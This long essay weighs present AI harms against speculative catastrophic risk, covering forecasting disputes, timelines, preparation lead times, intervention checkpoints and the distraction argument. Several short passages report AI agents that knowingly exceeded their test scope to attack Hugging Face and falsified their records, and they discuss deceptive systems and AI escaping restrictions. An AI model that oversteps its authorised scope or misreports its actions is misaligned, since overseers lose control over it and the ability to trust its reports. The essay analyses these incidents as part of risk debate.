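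This is a strong argument against trusting any particular number, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as that people who fear AI are more likely to forecast it, but they set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate it. They defend this by saying that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is. One reader of the essay asked whether the same uncertainty applied to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* existential risk.

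Another reader pointed out that the climate comparison is difficult because AI risk has no clear baseline. Climate scientists can estimate how much the world will warm if nobody does anything about emissions, then ask what a policy would change. It isn't clear what the risk from AI would be if nobody did anything about it, because a company that wants customers has to make its products do what people ask, and this is also part of making them safe.

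Defenders of forecasting can accept much of this. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that numerical forecasts let others check who has been right about AI progress and complement scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor also approve of forecasts about test scores and economic effects. They object to basing public policy on estimates of the probability of extinction. The defence is weaker here, because nobody would be alive to check the forecast if extinction happened.

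### What makes a risk speculative

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor give a more general reason for treating catastrophic misalignment differently. They define a *speculative risk* as one that might really be zero, where research or observation could settle whether it is. For example, early that year, astronomers put the chance that an asteroid called YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements gave the answer. No measurement will settle a forecast of a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade, because that forecast mostly reflects decisions that nobody has made yet.

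Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category as the asteroid, because the danger depends on assumptions that may be false. Their example is an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and takes over the world's resources to do it. They doubt that anyone would give such a system the opportunity, because a robot that stole from a shop when its owner asked for paperclips "as quickly as possible" would be withdrawn for repair long before anyone trusted it with a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power, but they regard this as an engineering problem that developers can test for.

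The attack on Hugging Face has since tested part of this argument. OpenAI's agents understood that the attack was out of scope, so literal-mindedness doesn't explain why they went ahead. They did so during the kind of test that is meant to reveal bad behaviour before it can hurt anyone outside. They didn't cause a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor could say that OpenAI can now fix the problem. But the assumption that a capable system might knowingly exceed its instructions is no longer speculative.

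The asteroid is also an awkward example for anyone who wants to give speculative risks less attention. Astronomers kept observing YR4 until they could rule out an impact, even though the true risk might have been zero. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that research could show whether the assumptions about misalignment hold, which suggests that a speculative risk is a good reason to fund research, at least before taking more drastic measures.

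### Growthers and base-raters

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very quickly and whose writers include Alexander, replied in 2025 that the distinction was incoherent. The distinction treats nuclear war as the ordinary kind of risk, but forecasters disagree about it too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten over the yearly risk of dying in one. A forecaster could start from a base rate of one nuclear conflict in about 80 years, but would have to abandon it if Vladimir Putin announced a nuclear war on television. Someone who knew the future would give each risk, nuclear war and AI catastrophe, a probability of either 0% or 100%.

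The last point goes too far, since it would also rule out any difference between predicting an asteroid's path and predicting next year's coin tosses. Narayanan and Kapoor only need a difference between questions that research can answer in time and questions that it can't. An AI catastrophe involves both. Researchers can investigate whether a particular kind of training produces systems that deceive people, but they can't measure how cautious rival companies will be in ten years. The AI Futures Project is right that this makes the AI case harder than nuclear war but not a different kind of problem.

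The group also argued that ignoring speculative risks would be a mistake even if the category made sense. Its main example was a post from 3 March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. *Growthers* looked at how fast cases were multiplying and expected a pandemic. *Base-raters* knew about the growth but thought very bad outcomes were unlikely, because the world usually doesn't change that quickly and simple trends rarely last. Cowen wasn't sure who was right, though he was becoming more worried. If cases double every five days, 100 cases become about 410,000 in two months, so anyone who waited for certainty would have started too late.

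The base-raters' habit is usually a good one. In 2003, the related SARS virus also spread across borders, but it died out after about 8,000 known cases. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that other scares came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, and sensibly asks only that people use their best judgment instead of treating uncertainty as safety. But Alexander himself warns that the lesson of the gunpowder story depends on which cases the teller picks, and the same is true of COVID.

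The growthers also had better evidence than anyone has about AI. The number of infections was itself a measure of the harm, and doctors knew roughly what share of patients became seriously ill. AI researchers can see that models are improving fast, but this doesn't show that harm is doubling every few months. A closer match for the infection count would be the number and severity of incidents in which AI systems escape their restrictions, but the few incidents so far aren't enough to show a trend.

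### Whether present harms are better evidenced

According to the 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, if AI is a normal technology, harms such as entrenched discrimination, inequality and the erosion of social trust become far more important than the catastrophic risks. The AI Futures Project pointed out that some of these harms are speculative too. For example, nobody knows whether AI will make people trust each other less, or has a precise model of how it would.

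Social trust is a good example because AI could plausibly raise or lower it. Fake videos might teach people to believe nothing they see. But Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average among people who held it, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that earlier technologies also disrupted societies, which is at least a relevant precedent. But they would then be reasoning from a loose reference class, as Freitas-Groff did, and it's hard to see why this should be allowed for trust and not for catastrophe.

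Jobs are a more important test because they were Acemoglu's main concern. He wrote in a 2021 article that firms that increased their use of AI by 1% reduced their hiring by about 1%. When Alexander followed the links for his Astral Codex Ten post, the closest support he found was a paper Acemoglu had co-written. The paper found that workplaces suited to AI cut other hiring as they recruited AI specialists, but it found no discernible relationship between exposure to AI and employment or wages across whole occupations or industries.

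These findings are compatible. If a bank hires ten fewer clerks and an insurer hires ten more, the total number of clerk jobs stays the same even though the bank's hiring has changed. Alexander concluded that there was at most "the weakest trace of a signal", and that this was a bad basis for an article telling people to focus on visible harms rather than speculative ones. He also expected AI to cause unemployment or underemployment fairly soon. So in 2021 both men were making forecasts about jobs, although Acemoglu presented his as a fact about the present.

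The evidence is better now, and more complicated. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published a study of payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Older workers in the same jobs saw no such fall. The same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records. They found that chatbots had made no significant difference to earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations they examined, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

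The American figure of 13% measures how far employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell relative to a comparison group, not the share of them who lost their jobs. If 100 jobs in the comparison group had grown to 110 while 100 exposed jobs shrank to 96, the gap would also be about 13%. Companies may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic, and higher interest rates made them cut back at about the time that chatbots arrived. Older colleagues escaped the decline, which is some evidence against this explanation, but firms that want to save money often stop recruiting beginners first.

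There is still little sign of harm in the economy as a whole. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who noted that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that looked easy to automate. So Acemoglu was probably right that AI would hurt some workers, but five years later the harm he considered most serious is still hard to find outside one age group.

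Other present harms have much stronger evidence. Leaked documents, satellite pictures and former prisoners' accounts confirm the surveillance of the Uyghurs, and Obermeyer's team measured the hospital algorithm's bias directly from patient records. The strength of the evidence depends on the harm and on the claim being made about it. It's easy to show that a company replaced its call centre with software, harder to show that the callers' town has fewer jobs as a result, and harder still to say how many. Scientists have the same difficulty saying how much climate change contributed to a hurricane.

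In their newer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions based on anticipated harms need a stronger justification than restrictions based on demonstrated ones, especially if a less restrictive remedy exists, but they don't rule them out. This is a better and more practical test than sorting risks into speculative and ordinary ones, because it connects the evidence to the proposed action. A 1% chance of catastrophe might justify paying for research but not banning a technology. Similarly, the payroll data might justify helping young programmers find work but not a general tax on software.

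### How people forecast an invasion of Taiwan

The Taiwan example shows how much people can say about an event without relying on its past frequency. The People's Republic of China has not invaded Taiwan in the 77 years since it was founded in 1949, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of 10 ÷ 88, or about 11%, for the next ten years. Nobody who follows the subject would rely on the rule alone, because it would give the same figure whether China were scrapping its landing ships or building hundreds more.

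The stated aims of China's leaders are a better place to start. They claim Taiwan as Chinese territory, a 2005 law authorises "non-peaceful means" in some circumstances, and Xi Jinping has refused to rule out force. In February 2023, William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had ordered the armed forces to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan, but that this didn't mean he had decided to do so. In December 2025, the Pentagon reported that China expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027.

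Analysts can also count the ships China could use to carry an army across the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. If the available ships can carry 20,000 soldiers at a time, an army of 200,000 needs ten crossings under fire. In 2025, pictures showed new Chinese barges that can join up to form a temporary pier, which would help land vehicles where there is no port. A full invasion would probably also require weeks of visible preparation, like the Russian troop build-up around Ukraine that American officials warned about before the attack in February 2022. Many experts saw those troops and still doubted that Putin would attack, so visible forces are better evidence of a government's capabilities than of its decisions.

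Surveys combine such evidence with judgment. At the end of 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts. Only about a quarter of the Americans and fewer than a fifth of the Taiwanese thought that China could then carry out an amphibious invasion, though most in both groups thought it could impose a blockade. Earlier that year, the think tank had published the results of a war game it ran 24 times. In most runs the invasion failed, with heavy losses on all sides. A war game shows what might happen if China attacks, but it doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

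The probability of an invasion of Taiwan is also subjective by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, because it has neither a good reference class nor a precise model. They could answer that political forecasters have earned some trust on similar questions. But governments act without an agreed probability. In 2024, Taiwan extended compulsory military service from four months to a year, a severe restriction on young men's freedom, because of a danger that experts can't quantify and that may never happen.

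### Which of this evidence exists for AI

Several leading AI companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence, and ignoring this would be as foolish as ignoring Beijing's claim to Taiwan. Narayanan and Kapoor ask in their essay on probabilities whether you would take seriously an unexplained 80% forecast that aliens will land within ten years. You shouldn't, but AI is different because companies are trying to build what is being forecast and are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

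However, the companies' aims are only evidence that they will try to build it. If China invades Taiwan, it will be because its leaders chose to, whereas no company wants to lose control of its product. Forecasting a loss of control is more like forecasting an accident at a new type of power station, where the builders' intentions matter less than whether the design works. The AI systems' reasoning might be a closer counterpart to a government's secret plans. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read what the agents wrote before they acted, which is more direct evidence than most spies obtain, although the agents had also falsified some of their records.

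The visible forces in the AI case are data centres, chips and test results. Analysts can count them about as well as they can count ships, and they are growing quickly. But nobody knows how much computing power it would take to produce an AI that people couldn't control, so analysts have no threshold to compare the count with. For Taiwan, they know what a landing ship does and roughly how many an invasion would need.

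There are also surveys, but experts disagree about more basic things on AI than on Taiwan. Specialists on Taiwan all agree on what an invasion is and that China might attempt one, but they argue over whether Xi will take the risk and whether his forces could succeed. In the forecasting tournament, participants disagreed partly because their worldviews differed in ways that went well beyond AI.

Exercises in which people play attackers are a counterpart to war games. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes one that RAND published in 2024. Teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and having a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. The result applies to models that are now long out of date. Carpenter and colleagues also ask whether the same teams might later have found a deadlier weapon or another, unforeseen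 way to use the model.

They worry most about this last possibility. A drug regulator knows what liver damage looks like and only has to find out how often a new drug causes it. With advanced AI, analysts can't list everything that might go wrong, and they tend to expect only the kinds of disaster that have happened before. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group should regularly invent detailed catastrophe scenarios and that a separate group of insurance underwriters should estimate how likely and how costly each would be.

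American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to imagine a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT and some radioactive caesium, on a Tuesday at 11 a.m. with a light wind from the southwest. The insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

You work out an average yearly loss by multiplying how often an event happens by how much it costs. A disaster that happens once a century and costs $200 billion costs an average of $2 billion a year. The Atlanta exercise supplies only the cost, because the insurers assume that the bomb has gone off. For AI, a similar exercise could usefully estimate the cost of a long power cut or a failed payment system. The frequency would still be a guess, and a detailed scenario might make the guess worse. In a study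 from the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California that causes a deadly flood than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America, though the first can't happen without the second. Carpenter and colleagues want detailed catastrophe scenarios, so their underwriters would have to watch for the same mistake.

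## Compare the timescales and the time needed to prepare

A distant danger can need work today if the precautions take long enough. Yet people also put near-term harm first simply because it is near. A parole decision this afternoon seems to deserve attention before a catastrophe in 2050, even if the evidence for both is equally good. The terms "near-term" and "long-term" refer to more than dates, however.

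### Four scales behind two labels

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found that researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" for a mixture of four things: how advanced the AI is (*capabilities*), how far in the future its effects fall (*impacts*), how well people understand the problem (*certainty*), and how much damage it could do (*extremity*). All four are scales with many intermediate points.

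The surveillance of the Uyghurs rates differently on each dimension. Its capabilities are near-term, because it uses face recognition and databases that already work. Its impacts are spread over time, since police detain people now but a habit of self-censorship could last for decades. The surveillance is certainly happening, but it's uncertain whether AI could keep the regime in power forever. On extremity, it is terrible for more than 11 million people but doesn't threaten humanity's survival. A rogue superintelligence would be far more advanced, more uncertain and more destructive, yet its impacts could come within a few years if the shortest forecasts are right.

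Each meaning of "long-term" supports different advice. If it means a danger is decades away, some of the work can wait. If it means the danger is speculative, research might settle whether it is real. But if it means the danger is enormous, that's a reason to start sooner.

People who don't separate these meanings can end up rebutting a claim their opponent didn't make. In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the danger of superhuman AI famous. Etzioni denied that such AI threatened humanity, and cited a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superintelligence being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two sides really disagreed about whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet.

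The labels also leave out some subjects, such as the long-term impacts of near-term AI. For example, today's algorithms might deepen inequality in ways that are hard to reverse. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe is another example. Prunkl and Whittlestone mostly worked on questions of this kind because they thought other researchers had neglected them.

### When forecasters expect more capable AI

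In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) proposed dropping the labels "short-term" and "long-term" because shorter forecasts had made them misleading. As late as 2021, forecasters usually put the arrival of AI that could rival humanity for control decades away. By 2024, many expected it within ten years. Häggström argued that calling something "long-term" when many leading experts think it may happen this decade "invites confusion".

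The labels "short-term" and "long-term" look even odder next to the other two cases in the 2021 dispute. The Pentagon puts China's readiness to win a war over Taiwan at the end of 2027, and the famine in Alexander's climate case was due by 2100. On the shortest forecasts, the "long-term" AI danger is about as close as the Taiwan date and some seventy years closer than the famine.

One of those forecasts appeared in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, expect AI to replace human AI researchers at some point in 2027. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from June, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050. Metaculus and AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, have also published dates. These forecasts are about different events:

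| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would do better with AI researchers and no people than with the best human researchers and no AI | Nobody deliberately slows development much | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually every task | The same | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
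| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test, does well on exams and programming problems, and assembles a model car | None | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, late 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | Even odds by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | More than half of a panel of forecasters agree that AGI exists | This happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |

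Some of the spread in forecasts comes from the definitions. An AI system could do excellent research without being able to assemble a toy car, and the forecast for a weaker Metaculus question that doesn't require a robot was August 2028. AI Impacts also asked researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and the answer was 2116, compared with 2047 for every task. Since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, most of that 69-year gap presumably comes from the wording.

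The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

The forecasts also change a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared events with *AI 2027*, a scenario they had written with Alexander and others. In that scenario, AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo moved his date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only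 slightly. By November, the group thought that AI was speeding up its own development by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

The main reason for the November change was one report. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that its models' benchmark scores were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%.

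A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast. But the report covers one company, and an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that heavy redaction makes METR's work harder to check. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

Kokotajlo's earlier estimates had moved even further. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts his median for AGI at about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Some of these dates are rough reconstructions from his answers to slightly different questions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of experts, found that every group had shortened its estimates, but none was reliable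 enough to rule an early arrival of AGI in or out.

### Fireworks, cannons and nuclear weapons

When nobody knows the date, a historical case can suggest when to start worrying, but the answer depends on how the case is matched to AI risks. Dionysus's example was a Gunpowder Safety Committee in 1400, which was centuries too early to do anything about nuclear weapons. In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander matched the weapons to the risks in two ways. If present AI harms are like fireworks that keep people awake, and long-term AI risk is like the Ottoman cannons, then Constantinople should worry about the long-term risk. If present harms are the cannons and long-term risk is nuclear weapons, it shouldn't.

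We therefore can't use the story to decide whether to worry about AI, but its cannons are useful for comparing timescales. The Ottomans battered the city's walls with them and captured it in 1453, 53 years after Dionysus's sensible engineer warned about them. His "immediate" risk was further away than most of the AI dates in the table. It was a better thing to work on because people could do something about it. Over the following century, Italian engineers developed low, thick walls that stood up to cannon fire much better. The Gunpowder Safety Committee, by contrast, had plenty of time but no idea how the future weapon would work.

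### Problems that were cheaper to fix early

Alexander gave the Y2K bug as an example of a problem where early work would have helped. To save space, early programmers stored years as two digits, so many programs would later have mistaken 2000 for 1900. He argued on Astral Codex Ten that people in 1970 couldn't have predicted the course of computing over the next thirty years, but could have predicted that two-digit years would eventually cause trouble. If they had changed the habit then, programmers wouldn't have had to rewrite so much code against a deadline in 1999.

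The Y2K bug is an unusually easy case, because the date was certain and the fix was to store the year with two more digits. But 1970 may have been too early to fix it. Computer memory was so expensive that leaving out the digits saved a significant amount of money, and companies scrapped many of those programs long before 2000. The best time to change was probably the 1980s, when memory was cheaper and programmers had not yet written much of the code that would still be running in 1999.

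Narayanan and Kapoor compared the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when, they wrote, it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They saw no need to plan for whatever comes after AI as a normal technology. In reply, the AI Futures Project gave four more examples of things people wish an earlier generation had done: build nuclear power stations, control the US federal debt, prescribe fewer antibiotics and build enough houses in big cities.

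In all four of the AI Futures Project's examples, people already knew the remedy. Alexander Fleming, for instance, warned about resistant bacteria in 1945, when he accepted the Nobel Prize for discovering penicillin. So the examples are good evidence that people put off remedies they know about, but weak evidence that anyone can prepare for a technology that doesn't exist yet. In 1780, for example, nobody could have written useful rules for household wiring.

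AI falls between antibiotics and electricity because some proposed remedies, such as reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, don't depend on how a future system will work. The AI Futures Project accepts that preparation is worth less the further away risks are, since they are harder to foresee and prevent, but argues that this discount is "less than infinitely large".

### A safeguard that takes ten years

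How early to start depends on how long the work takes. Here is a made-up example. Suppose engineers need ten years to build a safeguard against some future danger. If they start now, it will be ready in year 10. If they start five years late, it will be ready in year 15. The table shows how long people would be exposed to the danger without it:

| The danger arrives in | Start now | Start five years late |
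|---|---|---|
| Year 8 | 2 years unprotected | 7 years unprotected |
| Year 12 | None | 3 years unprotected |
| Year 20 | None | None |

If the danger arrives in year 8, the five-year delay adds five unprotected years. If it arrives in year 20, the delay does no harm. If the three dates are equally likely, the expected number of unprotected years is about 0.7 after starting now and 3.3 after starting late. If each unprotected year brings a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total chance is about 6.8% over seven such years, compared with 2% over two.

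The early dates matter most here, even if they're less likely than the later ones. Alexander thought in 2021 that the forecasts of the time were consistent with an AI catastrophe being "most likely far away" and with a chance of it coming tomorrow. A planner who looks only at the most likely date ignores that chance.

The last safe date to start is the date the danger arrives minus the time the work takes. Suppose a safeguard takes ten years to build and AGI is dangerous from the beginning. If AGI arrives in 2050, engineers have to start by 2040, but if it arrives in 2027, they had to start by 2017. They could still shorten the unprotected period by starting now, but this wouldn't help against a takeover in the first year.

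Forecasts that AGI will arrive very soon are therefore a reason to choose quicker measures or to delay the danger. Lifland and colleagues recommend an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 has much less reason to accept the cost of a pause now, and might prefer to spend the money on slow research.

The nearest problem isn't always the first one to work on. Someone who flies to Rome tomorrow and to India in three months should apply for the Indian visa before packing for Rome if the visa takes three months. Taiwan ordered 66 F-16 fighters in 2019 and was still waiting for nearly all of them six years later. A government that ordered aircraft only when it saw an invasion fleet gathering would get them far too late.

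Delay in fixing present harms also hurts people. Each month that a court keeps using a biased parole algorithm, more people stay in prison who should have gone home. It would be wrong to make them wait just because another problem takes longer to prepare for, unless the same people have to fix both problems and can't do so at once.

### Whether people will get later chances to stop

Some critics see less need to hurry because people will have several opportunities to stop a dangerous AI along the way. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the *checkpoints for intervention argument*. In shortened form, it goes:

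1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints. For example, people would have to build it, let it control the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons and fail to switch it off.
2. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. Therefore, people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

The psychologist Steven Pinker relied on the first checkpoint when he wrote that the way to deal with a Doomsday Computer was "don't build one". The Noema essay relies on a later checkpoint, arguing that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for electricity and chips. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, relied on the last checkpoint in 2016, when he asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to destroy them and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was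 warning of existential risk, though mainly from people misusing AI.

Swoboda and colleagues think that most of these checkpoints come too late. By definition, a superintelligence would be much better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. It could make money on financial markets, break into weapons systems, and copy itself to other computers before anyone switched it off.

They see more promise in the decision whether to build a dangerous system, but developers would have to recognise such a system in advance and agree not to build it. New abilities have often surprised developers, and tools for inspecting a model can give a plausible but wrong explanation of how it works. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, no leading company agreed to pause.

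The objection to the later checkpoints is partly true by definition, since a sufficiently capable opponent can overcome any obstacle. It also leaves out systems that can do damage but can't resist being shut down, like the agents that attacked real targets in July 2026. If AI improves gradually, people could have more checkpoints of this kind before any superintelligence exists. But if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, these checkpoints may be only months apart.

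The prospects for agreement have improved a little. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. But it is easier for companies to support a slowdown than to carry one out, and METR found that Anthropic's progress over the previous year had been about twice its historical rate.

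Even if the checkpoints are real, governments need to prepare for them in advance, because officials can't put everything they need in place within a week. To stop a dangerous training run, a government would need a test that reveals the danger, the legal power to act on the result and some way to check that foreign rivals had stopped too.

### When it is better to wait

Waiting for better information is still sometimes the right choice. Suppose, in another hypothetical case, that future AI will be either a descendant of today's language models or a new design of the kind LeCun favours. Each would need a different safeguard, which would cost $100 million and take four years to build. The danger is at least ten years away, and researchers will know in two years which design future AI will use.

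They should wait two years before picking a safeguard. If they pick one now, they have an even chance of picking the wrong one and having to pay again, so the expected cost is $150 million. If they wait, they pay $100 million and finish in year 6, with at least four years to spare.

But if the danger could arrive in year 5, waiting risks finishing the safeguard too late. Researchers could instead start both at once for $200 million and finish the right one in year 4, which might be well worth the extra $100 million.

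It also matters whether the information will come. Astronomers tracking the asteroid YR4 knew roughly when they could next observe it, so they could plan around that date. No such date exists for AI. AGI could arrive before experts agree on when it will, so it makes more sense to wait for a particular result, such as whether a safety method that works on one model also works on its successor.

The case for waiting is stronger when an early decision would be hard to reverse or would probably target the wrong thing. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, which suits a parole algorithm but not a chatbot that people can use for almost anything. Lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models before they passed the act in 2024, but they could add them to an existing draft.

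## Test whether attention to one risk is taken from the other

European lawmakers covered both parole algorithms and general-purpose models in the AI Act, but a regulator with six investigators may have to choose, so that any work on superintelligence takes time away from other work. The *distraction argument* is that this happens on a large scale, with attention to existential risk from AI reducing attention to the harm AI already does. If that is true, Acemoglu had a good reason to rank the two, but if it isn't, telling people to stop worrying about superintelligence does nothing for the victims of a biased algorithm.

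### The argument at its strongest

The argument became popular in 2023, after leading AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical harms first diverts money and lawmakers' attention. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also worried that speculation would crowd out nearer problems, although Buolamwini wants much tighter rules for companies like his. A House of Lords committee took a milder view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must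 not distract policymakers, but it didn't rule out a catastrophe.

Most of these people simply asserted that the distraction occurs. The Noema essay, by three academics and a Google vice president, explains how it could. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a dramatic topic can end up with more of it than anyone would have chosen to give. Put together, the argument goes:

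1. The institutions that deal with AI have limited money, staff and time, and can't quickly get more.
2. Work on existential risk uses some of these resources.
3. If the institutions did less of that work, they would use what they saved to reduce AI's present harms.
4. This would do more good.
5. Therefore, they should do less work on existential risk.

The first two premises are hard to deny. The third is a factual claim that data could support or undermine. The fourth depends on how likely and how bad the catastrophe is, so anyone making the distraction argument has to address that question. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone could accept the first three premises and conclude, as some people do, that the present harms are the distraction. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* recalls Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of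 the best-known writers on extinction by AI, complaining that small modern issues had derailed the effort to prevent it.

The Noema essay does defend the fourth premise by arguing that extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely. It compares this risk to that of a large asteroid strike, which would also be terrible but gets little money because it is improbable. The essay still supports some research on extinction and objects only to making it a global priority.

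### Which worries compete with which

Alexander doubted the third premise, so he tested whether concerns act as substitutes by looking for pairs that resembled the two AI risks. The closest in his Astral Codex Ten follow-up were "instead of worrying about nuclear war, worry about the civil war in Ethiopia" and "instead of worrying about pandemic preparedness, worry about people dying of pneumonia". Each compares a huge, uncertain danger with a smaller one that is already killing people. Both sounded wrong to him. He claimed nobody would say them, and joked that the two AI concerns must be the only substitutes "in the entire intellectual universe".

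His readers pointed out that people had said the second one, or something very like it, the year before. In early 2020, many commentators told the public to worry about flu instead of the new coronavirus. One reader had heard this from intelligent people as late as 10 March. COVID then killed roughly 350,000 Americans by the end of the year, several times the toll of a bad flu season. So people do argue this way, though this case gives little reason to trust the argument.

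Another reader defended the nuclear comparison. He had marched against nuclear weapons as a teenager and thought there was at least a 50% chance of a nuclear war in Europe. That war never came, but dozens of smaller ones did, and he now thought they deserved more of the world's worry. His view is reasonable, but it assumes that worrying about nuclear war didn't help to prevent one.

Whether two worries compete depends on what they would be competing for. One reader gave the example of debating time in the US Congress, where a minute spent on one bill can't be spent on any other. The reader's opposite example was philosophy students talking late at night, who have time to worry about everything. Most cases fall between these two.

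A different reader thought the scarce resource was the public's patience for strange claims. On this view, campaigners get two or three chances in a generation to convince people that a danger out of science fiction is real. Warnings about superintelligence would then compete with other strange warnings, such as that aliens might pick up our radio signals, but not with warnings about biased parole algorithms, which don't sound strange and so don't need this patience. Warnings about biased algorithms could still lose credibility if talk of superintelligence made everyone who worries about AI look silly, which another reader took to be Acemoglu's real complaint.

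The commenter who called worry about Taiwan a "strict substitute" for worry about AI seems to contradict Alexander, who treated unrelated worries as neutral. Suppose a parliament that sits for 1,000 hours a year, 20 of them on present AI harms, adds a 10-hour debate on Taiwan. If the time comes evenly from all its other business, present AI harms lose 1% of their 20 hours, which is 12 minutes. The commenter is right that there is a loss, but it's too small to matter, so Alexander's view holds too.

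Now suppose the parliament debates superintelligence for 10 hours instead, and takes the time from the hours set aside for AI. Present harms lose half their time. A shared topic can therefore make two worries worse rivals, if someone has fixed a budget for that topic. It can also make them allies, if the debate on superintelligence persuades members to set aside more time for AI. The table shows how this works for four budgets:

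| Budget | What competes for it | Does superintelligence take from present AI harms? | Does Taiwan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General debating time in a parliament | Every bill and every crisis | Slightly | Slightly |
| A technology reporter's week | Stories about technology | Yes, unless editors respond by hiring more reporters | Hardly ever |
| A public institute for AI risks | Different AI risks | Yes, until its budget grows | No |
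| A private fund for preventing human extinction | AI catastrophe, pandemics, nuclear war | No, because present harms would not have received the money | No |

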